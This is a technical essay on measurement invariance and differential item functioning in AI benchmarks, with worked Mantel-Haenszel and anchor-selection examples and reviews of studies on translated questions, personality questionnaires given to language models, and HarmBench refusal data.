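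| Level | What must be the same in every group | What analysts can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which benchmarks measure which ability | the structure of abilities, but not scores |
| Metric | also the loadings | the spread of ability, its relations with other variables, and gaps within groups |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | average abilities |
| Strict | also the spread of the errors | the whole distribution of scores at a given ability |

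The metric and scalar rows follow the usual rules, as set out in *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of strain at work in different cultures. The comparison of gaps follows from the equation. Suppose a unit of ability adds 10 points in both groups, but we don't know the intercepts. Group A's newest model scores 66 and its predecessor 56, while group B's newest model scores 70 and its predecessor 50. Subtracting one score from the other within a group cancels the intercept, so A gained one unit of ability and B gained two. We still can't tell which newest model is more able.

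Comparing the average abilities of two groups requires equal intercepts. Suppose that groups A and B both have an average ability of 1, and that the expected score on a benchmark is 40 + 10η, where η is a model's ability. Both groups should average 50. But if group A's models are familiar with the answer format, and this adds 6 points to their scores at every ability, their intercept is 46 and their average is 56. An analyst who assumes an intercept of 40 for both groups would calculate an average ability of (56 − 40)/10 = 1.6 for A and 1.0 for B, and wrongly conclude that A's average ability is 0.6 higher.

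Comparing A's results with those on other benchmarks might reveal the mistake. If the same equation holds on three more benchmarks and A has no format advantage on them, those three imply an ability of 1, while the first implies 1.6. But if A has the same 6-point advantage on all four, they all imply 1.6, and comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

Psychometricians disagree about whether strict invariance matters. Wu, Li and Zumbo call it necessary for comparing a construct across groups. Most studies don't test it, according to *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems*, because unequal errors don't affect how differences in average ability are interpreted. Whether it is needed depends on the claim. Suppose equally able models in two groups have an expected score of 55, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 5 in one group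 and 10 in the other. The group averages are comparable, but a company that accepts every model scoring above 60 will accept 16% of the first group and 31% of the second.

To test the levels, analysts fit the equation to all groups together, add one set of equalities at a time, and check whether the fit becomes noticeably worse. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, which validates a questionnaire about young children, accepts the next level if the CFI, a standard index of fit, falls by no more than 0.010. It also acknowledges that there is no consensus on the best index or cut-off.

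When items are single questions with right or wrong answers, the loading corresponds to the item's discrimination and the intercept is related to its difficulty. The analyst can then check for differential item functioning (DIF) one question at a time. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) applies both methods to mood ratings from Minnesota and China.

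### Choosing groups and matching on ability

A DIF analysis starts with a choice of groups, such as the models of two developers, or reasoning and non-reasoning models. Truong and Koyejo also suggest comparing base models with those trained on human feedback. The groups can be generations of models too, since an item may become easier over time if its answer leaks. In a comparison of languages, the same models usually answer both the original questions and their translations. A lower score on a translated question is impact if the models are really weaker in that language, but DIF if the question was mistranslated.

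Comparisons of humans with AI need particular care because people often rely on similar averages, which can be weak evidence that a test works for both. Sühr and colleagues show this for personality questionnaires. Many of these include reversed items, on which agreement counts against the trait. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model that answers every item with 4 scores 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reversed ones, so it averages 3 if there are equal numbers of each. Human averages in one reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model looks typically human even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

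Next, the analyst matches models on ability, usually by total score. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 models. On some item, models with low total scores succeed 30% of the time and models with high total scores 70% of the time, in both groups. If 80 of A's models and 20 of B's have high scores, A succeeds 62% of the time overall and B 38%. A's odds of success are 2.7 times B's, but the two groups do equally well at each level of total score, so the item shows no differential item functioning (DIF).

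The matching score should include the item under test. Suppose a test has two Rasch items of difficulty 0, all of A's models have an ability of 1, and all of B's have an ability of 0. If we test item 2 for DIF and match on item 1 alone, then among the models that solve item 1, 73% of A's and 50% of B's also solve item 2. This looks like DIF, though both items are invariant. If we match on the total of the two items, models with a total of 1 solve item 2 half the time in both groups.

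This works because the total score is a sufficient statistic for ability in the Rasch model. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) discusses when matching on an observed score leads to the same conclusion as comparing response curves. The two methods can disagree when items have unequal discriminations. In the earlier example of two items with discriminations of 1 and 2, models that solved exactly one item had solved the steeper one in 12% of cases at an ability of 0 and in 27% at an ability of 1. Matching on the total would suggest an odds ratio of 2.7 between groups with these two abilities, although neither item has DIF. The problem is smaller on long tests, where the total determines ability more precisely.

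### A worked Mantel-Haenszel test

Truong and Koyejo call the Mantel-Haenszel procedure the most widely used method of detecting differential item functioning (DIF). *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) discusses this use. The analyst divides models into strata by total score, compares the groups' odds of success on the item within each stratum, and combines the results into a common odds ratio. For example, there might be two strata, each with 50 models from each group.

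| Stratum | Group A succeeds | Group B succeeds | Ratio of A's odds to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low total score | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 2.67 |
| High total score | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 2.67 |

For each stratum, we multiply A's successes by B's failures and divide by the number of models in the stratum. The sum of these values is the numerator of the common odds ratio. The denominator is the same sum with A's failures and B's successes:

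(20 × 40/100 + 40 × 20/100) / (30 × 10/100 + 10 × 30/100) = 16/6 = 2.67

At the same total score, group A's odds of solving the item are 2.67 times group B's. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts this ratio to its delta scale by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35. This gives −2.35 × 0.98 = −2.30, where the negative sign means that the item is harder for group B than for group A at the same total score.

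ETS sorts items into categories A, B and C. According to *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!*, an item belongs in category C, "moderate to large", if its DIF is at least 0.64 in log-odds (1.5 on the delta scale) and significantly greater than 0.43 (1 on the delta scale). This item's DIF of 0.98 easily meets the first condition. The standard error is 0.32, so the DIF is about three standard errors above zero but only 1.7 above 0.43. A one-sided test gives a p-value of about 4%, which puts the item in C. *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, from the manual for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, specifies a two-sided test, which gives a p-value of about 9% and puts the item in category B, "slight to moderate".

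Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the strict rule for category C often detects little of the DIF that exists, even in large samples. Ignoring significance would instead flag items that have no DIF. In a simulated example, Truong and Koyejo mark items whose odds ratio is above 1.5 or below 1/1.5. With the standard error in our case, about a fifth of items without DIF would fall outside that range by chance.

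A large odds ratio can still mean a small difference in success rates. If B solves an item 95% of the time and A's odds of solving it are 2.67 times as high, A solves it 98% of the time.

### Logistic regression and likelihood-ratio tests

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure can miss an item that favours different groups at different levels of ability. Suppose we swap the groups in the high stratum, so that A solves the item 30 times out of 50 and B 40 times. The odds ratio is then 2.67 in the low stratum and 0.375 in the high one. The common odds ratio is (8 + 3)/(3 + 8) = 1, the same value we would expect for an item with no DIF.

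Logistic regression can detect this pattern because it allows the groups' advantage to change with the score:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁s + β₂g + β₃sg

Here s is the matching score, which we can code as 0 in the low stratum and 1 in the high one, and g is the group, coded as 1 for A and 0 for B. In the original case, β₂ is 0.98 and β₃ is 0, so A has the same advantage in both strata. In the swapped case, β₂ is still 0.98 but β₃ is −1.96, so A's advantage goes from 0.98 in the low stratum to −0.98 in the high one.

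A multi-group likelihood-ratio test matches models on estimated ability instead of an observed score. The analyst fits the two-parameter model to both groups twice, holding the anchor items' parameters equal across groups each time. The first fit gives the tested item a single difficulty and discrimination, and the second gives it separate values for each group. If the item has no DIF, twice the increase in log-likelihood from the first fit to the second should exceed 5.99 in about 5% of large samples.

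| Method | What it matches on | DIF it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel | strata of total score | mostly uniform | advantages in opposite directions cancel |
| Logistic regression | total score | uniform and non-uniform | assumes that log-odds rise in a straight line with the score |
| Multi-group likelihood ratio | estimated ability | uniform and non-uniform | needs sound anchors and a response model that fits |

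The likelihood-ratio test is in principle the best suited to AI benchmarks, because their items often differ in discrimination. But it also needs the most data, because it estimates item parameters separately for each group. A reasonable compromise is to screen all items with one of the simpler methods and retest the ones it flags with a likelihood-ratio test.

None of the methods works well with few models. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* cites a simulation study in which 200 test-takers were enough to detect only severe DIF, and a single developer may have released a dozen models. If every count in the worked case were a tenth as large, the odds ratio would still be 2.67, but its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 20. Ten fine-tuned versions of one base model also provide less information than ten unrelated models.

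Testing many items also causes false alarms. At a significance level of 5%, a benchmark of 1,000 invariant questions would produce about 50 of them. An analyst who suspects a particular feature, such as LaTeX formulas, can reduce both problems by testing all the questions with that feature as a bundle. Wallin and Huang describe SIBTEST, a procedure that does this.

### Cleaning the anchor set and refitting

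If the total score includes items with DIF, matching on it pairs models that differ in ability. Analysts therefore often remove the flagged items from the score, rematch the models and retest every item, repeating this until the set of remaining items (the anchors) stops changing. Psychometricians call this purification. Zwick's 2012 review found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction but can reduce it when the DIF is balanced between the groups. The review recommends purification when the likely pattern is unknown.

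A stable set of anchors can still be wrong. Each round judges items against the current anchors, so bad anchors can make sound items look faulty and hide faulty ones. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds that the usual p-values aren't reliable after purification, because the analyst uses the same data to choose the anchors and test the items.

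The last step is to estimate abilities again, with separate parameters for the flagged items in each group, and check whether the original claim still holds. If A's models still lead B's by about the same amount, DIF on those items doesn't undermine the claim. Wallin and Huang recommend repeating the comparison with other plausible sets of anchors. If the conclusion changes between sets, it depends on an assumption about the anchors that has to be justified separately.

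The number of flagged items is a poor guide to how much total scores are affected. If one question favors group A by 10 percentage points at a given ability and another favors group B by 10, the effects cancel in the expected totals. But if 40 questions on a 100-question test each favor A by 5 points, A's expected total is two correct answers higher than B's at the same ability. Few of those 40 questions might be flagged, because a 5-point advantage on one question would be very hard to detect with the number of models available.

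### Why the analyst has to assume that some items are invariant

Suppose every item is easier for group A by the same amount c on the ability scale. For a model in group A with ability θ, the log-odds of success on an item with discrimination a and difficulty b are

a(θ − (b − c)) = a((θ + c) − b)

The left side keeps the model's ability at θ and lowers the item's difficulty by c, while the right side keeps the item's ordinary difficulty and raises the model's ability by c. The two sides are equal for every model in the group and every item, so both descriptions assign the same probability to any given set of answers. However much data we collect, we can't tell whether all the items favour group A or its models are more able.

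Suppose group A's models solve two Rasch items 73% and 50% of the time, and group B's models solve them 50% and 27% of the time. Either group A's models are one unit more able, or both items are one unit easier for them.

An interval scale already allows this shift, but here each group can have its own. If discriminations can also differ between groups, each group can have its own unit too. An item whose parameters can differ freely between groups is in effect two items, so the groups are like two sets of models that share no benchmark. As in that case, one item known to have equal parameters in both groups gives them a common zero and unit.

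The choice of this item matters. The next table extends an example from Wallin and Huang, in which groups A and B are equally able. Five Rasch items favour A by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. Each row gives the advantages an analyst with unlimited data would estimate under a different assumption.

| Assumption | Items 1, 2 and 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Estimated lead of A in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
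| Items 1 to 3 are invariant | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Advantages average zero | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Item 5 is invariant | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

All three rows fit the answers equally well. In the last row, the most biased item appears unbiased, the three sound items appear biased against A, and A gets a false lead of 0.8. Only the differences between items are the same in every row. Item 5 always favours A by 0.8 more than item 1 does, so the two can't both be invariant, but the answers don't show which one is biased.

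With a single item, there are no such differences to examine. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (Padgett, 2026) compares countries' answers to one survey question about happiness. Indonesians gave higher answers than expected, and Padgett concedes that they may be happier or may tend to give higher answers to such questions.

Statistical methods that don't require known anchors rely instead on an assumption about the pattern of DIF. Chen and colleagues choose the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute advantages. For Rasch items, this means setting the median advantage to zero. This method gives the correct first row of the table, and it always works for Rasch items if more than half are invariant.

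The method can fail if most items favour the same group. Suppose items 1 and 2 are invariant and items 3, 4 and 5 all favour A by 0.6. The median is then 0.6, so the method would treat the three biased items as invariant, overestimate A's ability by 0.6 units and flag the two invariant items as biased against A. This could happen if one developer's training data included most of a public benchmark's questions. Evidence from outside the answers would then be more useful than another statistical criterion. Truong and Koyejo recommend keeping a private pool of questions to detect such contamination. New questions that no developer has seen would also be better candidates for anchors, though they could still favour one group in other ways.

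### Partial invariance and alignment

Partial invariance is the most direct response to a few faulty items. The analyst holds some items' parameters equal across groups and lets the others differ. In the five-item example, holding items 1 to 3 equal and freeing items 4 and 5 correctly gives no difference in average ability. The freed items still help rank models within each group, but they no longer affect the comparison between groups. That comparison is therefore less precise with few anchors, but adding anchors increases the risk of including a faulty one.

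When there are many groups, it may be impossible to find items that are exactly invariant in all of them. The alignment method doesn't require any. It first fits a configural model, in which each group has its own loadings and intercepts, and then chooses each group's average and spread of ability so that as many of these parameters as possible nearly agree across groups. This changes only the zero and unit of each group's ability scale, so the model fits exactly as well as before. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* applies it to an eight-item health questionnaire.

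The criterion for "nearly agree" can affect which solution alignment chooses. Alignment gives each difference between groups a penalty of roughly its square root, so one large difference gets a smaller penalty than several small ones that add up to the same amount. A difference of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.89, while four differences of 0.2 get a total penalty of 1.79. The table shows how three penalties would rank the solutions for the five items.

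| Lead credited to A | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| 0.28 | 0.61 | 1.68 | 2.87 |
| 0.8 | 1.96 | 2.60 | 3.13 |

The absolute values and the square roots both favour the correct lead of zero. Squares favour 0.28 because they spread the disagreement over all five items. The same problem can arise in another approach, approximate invariance, in which a Bayesian analyst assumes in advance that differences between groups follow a normal distribution around zero. This assumption penalises the squares of the differences, so with little other information about the groups' averages, it would push the estimate towards 0.28.

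Alignment is a good choice when most items work in nearly the same way for all groups and a few work very differently. If most of a benchmark's items favour one developer, alignment fails in the same way as the median.

Sometimes the analyst doesn't know the groups either. For example, some models may have memorised part of a benchmark, with no record of which ones. Mixture models estimate group membership and DIF together. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) develops one that assumes most items have no DIF. The ambiguity between ability and DIF remains, since each hidden group can have its own shift. Wallin and Huang also warn that a better fit with two hidden groups isn't by itself evidence of DIF, because the groups may differ only in ability.

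### Item bias or a second ability

An item shows DIF when models from different groups perform differently on it despite having the same matching score. This may be because the item requires a second ability that the matching score doesn't capture. Suppose the log-odds of success are θ₁ on most questions of a programming benchmark and θ₁ + θ₂ on the rest, where θ₁ is skill at writing code and θ₂ is skill at finding errors in it. Models in group A have a θ₂ of 1 and models in group B have a θ₂ of 0. Among models with a θ₁ of 0, those in A solve the second kind of question 73% of the time and those in B 50% of the time. These questions favour A by 1 in log-odds when models are matched on θ₁ alone, but show no DIF when models are matched on both abilities.

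Whether this counts as bias depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Finding errors is part of programming, so A's advantage is real and a programming score should reflect it. If θ₂ were familiarity with LaTeX in a mathematics test, the same numbers would indicate bias. Statistical tests can't distinguish these cases, because the models' answers would be identical in both.

An unbalanced benchmark can produce DIF even if every question is sound. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. On a test made up of these two subjects, the total score would mostly reflect law, so the chemistry questions would show DIF in favour of a developer whose models are strong in chemistry. Scoring the two subjects separately would solve this without removing any questions.

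To investigate a flagged item, the analyst can fit a statistical model with two abilities and check whether the DIF disappears. If it does, that supports the explanation that a second ability is involved but doesn't identify that ability. An experiment can identify it. For example, an analyst who suspects that the LaTeX formatting matters can rewrite the formulas in plain text and run all the models on both versions, restarting them in between. If A's advantage disappears on the plain-text version, the format caused it. If the advantage remains, it has another cause, which may be a real difference in mathematical skill.

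## What invariance checks have found in AI benchmarks

Researchers have begun to run these checks on AI data, comparing translations of the same questions, people with language models, and models from different developers. In most comparisons, they found items that work differently between groups. Model rankings often changed little anyway, and several samples were too small to detect any but very large differences.

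### Translated questions

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard tested whether items keep the same parameters when translated. They ran 102 models on MGSM's 250 mathematics questions in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions in seven languages from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU. All the models were instruction-tuned and open-weight, with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

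Difficulty carried over moderately well between languages. In the Rasch model, the average rank correlation for a pair of languages was 0.50 on MGSM and 0.52 on MMLU. Discrimination hardly carried over, with an average correlation of about 0.10 on both benchmarks. Noisy estimates explain only a little of this. When the researchers split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately in the same language, the discriminations correlated at 0.61 on MGSM. Correcting for that noise still leaves the correlation between languages below 0.15.

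They then tested individual items for DIF relative to English, using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF, average | 48% | 32% |
| Language with the fewest | 34% | 21% (Spanish) |
| Language with the most | 63% (Swahili and Telugu) | 69% (Swahili) |
| Average size of the shift in difficulty | 1.14 | 1.50 |

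A shift of 1.14 is large. If a model solves a question half the time in English, it solves the translation 24% or 76% of the time, depending on the direction of the shift. But sampling error inflates the average of absolute shifts. MMLU has the larger average shift but the smaller share of statistically significant shifts, which suggests that its question difficulties are estimated less precisely.

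Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions translate more reliably than others from the more stable order of their difficulties. Yet within MMLU, the science and mathematics group has the highest share of items with DIF, at 45%, compared with 24% in the humanities. These findings can both be true because widely spread difficulties can stay in the same order despite large shifts, and a test detects more DIF where it can estimate difficulties more precisely. A stable order is therefore weak evidence that individual items are invariant.

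These results matter less for comparing models than the DIF rates suggest. Every model answered every language version, so a clumsy translation made a question harder for all of them. Two models tested in Swahili on the same questions can still be ranked by their ability in Swahili. Model rankings were also similar across languages. The researchers selected half of the items using Rasch difficulties from one language, then compared models' ranking on those items with their ranking on the full benchmark in another language. For models left out of the fit, the median correlation was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on MMLU. The MGSM figure is less impressive than it looks, because a random half of the questions gives a correlation of about 0.96 within a single language.

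The shifts undermine the use of English difficulties to score answers in another language. If the shifts on MGSM were independent and normally distributed, a model's estimated ability would typically be off by about 0.3 on a 25-question test and by 0.1 on all 250 questions. Short adaptive tests, which save money by asking only a few well-chosen questions, are the most vulnerable to this error. Larger models might show different shifts, and both benchmarks consist of questions translated from English, so the results may not apply to questions originally written in other languages.

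### Tests designed for people

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's exam results with the distribution of human scores. Sühr and colleagues object to reading such comparisons as evidence of human traits. They illustrate the problem with an item meant to reflect open-mindedness, from a 60-item personality questionnaire. The item asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things".

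In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to one version of GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25. The square of the loading is the share of variation in answers to the item that open-mindedness accounts for, which is 36% for people and 6% for GPT-4.

The five personality components together explain much less of GPT-4's answers than of people's. The loadings come from principal components analysis, and rotated axes can't account for the difference, because rotation doesn't change the sum of an item's squared loadings. Across all five components, that sum is 0.42 for people and 0.18 for GPT-4.

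A better objection is that the human loadings come from differences between people, while GPT-4's come from randomness across 100 runs of one model. One person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues report that they also found no invariance when they created variation in other ways, such as telling the model to answer as different personas. They had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. The example is a useful demonstration but not a formal test of invariance.

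Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three language models on two personality questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires don't validly measure similar traits in the models, and that the models may not have these traits at all.

Whether language models' answers preserve the human factor structure can depend on the questionnaire. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which examines language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, reports that their answers preserved it on a questionnaire about work performance. On a 17-item questionnaire about work engagement, the models' loadings looked even closer to the human ones, but chance would produce much of that resemblance.

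The measure of resemblance is the congruence coefficient, which for two lists of loadings x and y is

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

This coefficient can be high even when two sets of loadings have little in common. Suppose three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 in people and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 in a language model. The items that reflect the trait best and worst in people swap places in the model, yet φ is 0.86 because all the loadings are positive. On the engagement questionnaire, the average φ was also 0.86, but the average expected by chance was 0.76. Ten language models had respectable values that were still within the range expected by chance.

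*Plausible but Not Valid* also finds that, on the four questionnaires it covers, a single general factor explained 8 to 12 percentage points more of the common variation in the models' answers than in people's. This means the models distinguish less between related traits than people do, so a researcher who used them to study how such traits differ would underestimate the differences.

All three sources are about traits and attitudes, so they don't show that exam questions work differently for AI models. But inferring that a model has a lawyer's ability from its percentile on a bar exam requires the same kind of check. Even the work-performance questionnaire, which kept its structure, showed only configural invariance, which isn't enough to justify comparing averages.

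### Models from different developers

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues tested whether HarmBench items work the same way for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They used results for 81 models on 398 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard. Two language models had judged each response, and the researchers counted it as a success only if both gave it a perfect safety score.

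They sorted the models into three bands of estimated refusal ability and applied the Mantel-Haenszel procedure within each band. To limit false alarms, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses without DIF and set the cutoff so that only 5% of the sets produced any flag. They also ran a logistic regression as a check.

| Models matched on | Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
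|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 |
| Separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright requests | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for seven kinds of harm | 2 | 5 |

Standard requests ask for something harmful directly, contextual requests embed it in a longer scenario, and copyright requests ask for protected text. If one developer's models are better at declining copyright requests and worse at declining the others, matching models on their overall score makes the copyright items show DIF, just as chemistry questions can on a test dominated by law. This would explain why most of the flags vanish with separate scores, but Stewart and colleagues warn that they could also vanish because the separate scores come from the same items as the test and can absorb real differences between developers.

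The flagged items can't account for a large lead by themselves. If all 13 favoured the same developer by 40 percentage points, its overall success rate would rise by 1.3 points. The mix of requests matters more. A quarter of the items concern copyright, and the gap between the two developers' overall scores partly depends on that share, so it is safer to compare them separately on each of the three kinds of request. One of the two judges was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. If it judged responses in a familiar style more leniently, that could also look like DIF.

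A comparison of closed and open-weight models produced no DIF flags, although the closed models averaged 0.78 and the open-weight models 0.51. This could be impact without DIF, but the test probably had little chance of finding DIF, because few models from groups with such different averages are likely to share an ability band.

Whole benchmarks can show DIF, just as single items can. Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models score above the ECI's predictions on GeoBench, while several Claude models score below them. These residuals amount to DIF by developer, since the predictions already take each model's overall capability into account. Burnham found that Claude models tend to combine strong coding with weak vision, which suggests the opposite pattern on coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified.

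Locating photographs and fixing software are real skills, so these residuals needn't indicate bias. But they mean that a model's ECI depends on which benchmarks it was tested on. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark implies a capability 0.4 units above what its other scores imply, on the scale where GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.21 apart. If the model has results on ten equally informative benchmarks, this one raises its estimated capability by about 0.04 units. If it has results on only four, the increase is 0.1, almost half the gap between those two models.

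### How many abilities the benchmarks measure

DIF that disappears after matching on narrower scores suggests that the benchmark measures more than one ability. Stewart and colleagues tested this on HarmBench by hiding a fifth of the results and predicting them with different response models. A Rasch model with a single ability gave the hidden results an average probability of 72% (a geometric mean, calculated from the reported log-loss). A model with separate abilities for standard, contextual and copyright requests gave them 77%.

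The corresponding two-parameter models improved from 63% to 77%, but this comparison exaggerates how much worse a model does when it assumes one ability. With one ability, the two-parameter model did worse than the Rasch model, though it should fit at least as well. The fitting procedure probably missed the best solution, since the reported AIC implies that the model fitted the training data just as badly, which rules out overfitting.

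Most of the separation comes from the copyright items. Abilities on standard and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.79, while ability on copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Without the copyright items, moving from one ability to two raised the average probability only from 75% to 76%. Stewart and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised that text, and much less on whether it recognises a request as harmful.

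A much larger data set gives a similar picture for capabilities. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for open models. Its six benchmarks include IFEval, a test of following instructions, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of items and compared six possible structures. They preferred a bifactor model, in which the log-odds of success on an item from benchmark k are

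a₀g + aₖsₖ − b

Here g is a general ability that affects every item, sₖ is an additional ability specific to that benchmark, a₀ and aₖ are the item's discriminations on g and sₖ, and b sets the item's difficulty.

On held-out answers, the bifactor model gave a random correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a random wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a model with only general ability (g). General ability thus accounts for most of the predictive accuracy, but the specific abilities add some. A model with six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark, also reached 95%, but it fitted the correlations between items worse because it allows no relation between benchmarks.

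Benchmark names are an imperfect guide to what the items share. When Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Even after they accounted for every structure, pairs of items remained correlated, which violates the assumption that answers are independent at a given ability.

Models evaluated with a chat template, the formatting that instruction-tuned models expect, scored 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval and 1.03 units lower on the one specific to MuSR. If we matched models on g alone, we would find DIF in favour of the models with a template on IFEval items and against them on MuSR items. Which group scores higher overall could depend on how many items each benchmark contributes.

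### When one score still ranks models usefully

A single score can rank models well even when it depends on several abilities. A model that is better than another on every ability has the higher expected score on any mix of items, provided that greater ability never lowers the chance of answering an item correctly. When models have different strengths, how well the score ranks them depends heavily on how closely the abilities are correlated.

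Suppose one benchmark gives two abilities equal weight and another weights them 80 to 20. If the abilities are normally distributed with the same spread, we can calculate how often the benchmarks rank two random models in the same order. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Correlation between the abilities | Example | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | standard and contextual requests on HarmBench | 93% |
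| 0.45 | standard and copyright requests on HarmBench | 89% |
| 0 | unrelated abilities | 83% |
| −0.5 | abilities that trade off against each other | 74% |

Hardy and colleagues ranked models by general ability instead of the leaderboard's average. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86, and about 83% of pairs of models kept their order. The pairs that switched mostly had similar overall scores, so the top of a leaderboard is the hardest part to rank correctly. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but of the roughly 40 models in the top 1%, only one did.

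Not all of that reshuffling shows that the leaderboard was wrong. The estimates of general ability came from a regression that also used each model's size, tuning and contributor, so two models with identical answers could receive different ability estimates. A researcher plotting the scores of thousands of models against their size can still reasonably use a single score, but a company choosing between the top two models should compare them on the abilities it needs.

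Gaps between scores are less robust than ranks, and can change with the weighting even when every weighting gives the same order. Suppose there are two abilities, and model B is one unit better than model A on the first only, while model C is one unit better than B on the second only. The gap between A and B is the same size as the gap between B and C if the abilities are weighted equally, but four times as large if they are weighted 80 to 20.

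### Whether the data can support these tests

Item response models came from settings with many test-takers and few items, whereas AI benchmarks usually have few models and many items. Adding items makes the estimate of a model's ability more precise, but a more precise estimate of an item's difficulty requires more models. With 81 models, a discrimination of 1 and abilities known exactly, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least 0.22, and it rises to about 0.5 if 95% of the models solve the item.

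Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, used simulated data, for which the true parameters are known, to test four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated answers under three response models. Across 18,000 conditions, they found that classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the methods that scale to them could give unreliable item parameters and rankings of AI models when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed.

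When models' abilities are clustered, an item's difficulty can be hard to estimate. Suppose half the models have an ability of −2 and half an ability of 2, and all the weak models fail an item that all the strong ones pass. A steep response curve fits these answers almost perfectly whether the item's difficulty is −1, 0 or 1. The estimate then depends on the analyst's prior assumptions or on where the software stops.

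Dhar and colleagues saw a similar problem in real data. They fitted the same answers with two methods, variational inference in the popular package py-irt and a direct search for the most probable parameters. For the Rasch model, the two methods' difficulty estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93. For the two-parameter model, their discrimination estimates correlated at only 0.13, because the variational method pushed them towards zero. Stewart and colleagues used variational inference in the same package, which may explain why their two-parameter model with one ability fitted poorly. Their Rasch result is therefore better evidence that HarmBench measures more than one thing.

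Counting models also overstates how much information they provide. As Hardy and colleagues point out, many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. They tend to share training data, and so are likely to share mistakes. If n models fall into families of m, and errors within a family have a correlation of r, the number of independent models that would give an average equally precise is

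n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 4,000 models in families of 40, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the effective sample size is about 195. Hardy and colleagues allow for shared effects among models from the same contributor, but two contributors may have fine-tuned the same base model, so some dependence between models probably remains.

Dependence between models makes false alarms more likely. If several of a developer's models inherit the same quirk from one base model, a test that treats them as independent may flag DIF because of a single accident of training. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the number of flags in their comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic.

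Small samples create the opposite risk, that real DIF goes unnoticed. The HarmBench comparison had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. For an item that half the models solve, the standard error of the difference in log-odds between groups of that size is about 0.74, even if all the models are independent. ETS's threshold for moderate to large DIF, 0.64, is smaller than one standard error. With a standard correction for testing 398 items, an observed difference would need to reach about 2.9 to count as significant, for example a success rate of 81% in one group and 19% in the other.

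The absence of a flag therefore does not show that an item is invariant. To support a claim of invariance, an analyst should first decide how much DIF would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the item's DIF lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.64, this takes at least 75 independent models from each developer, even if the estimated difference is zero. Few developers have released that many models, let alone that many independent ones.

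Testing items in bundles is more realistic. Averaging the differences over 50 items reduces the standard error from 0.74 to about 0.11 if the errors are independent across items. The actual reduction is smaller because errors are rarely independent. A model that fails one item in a bundle often fails similar ones for the same reason.

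## Comparing generations of models on one scale

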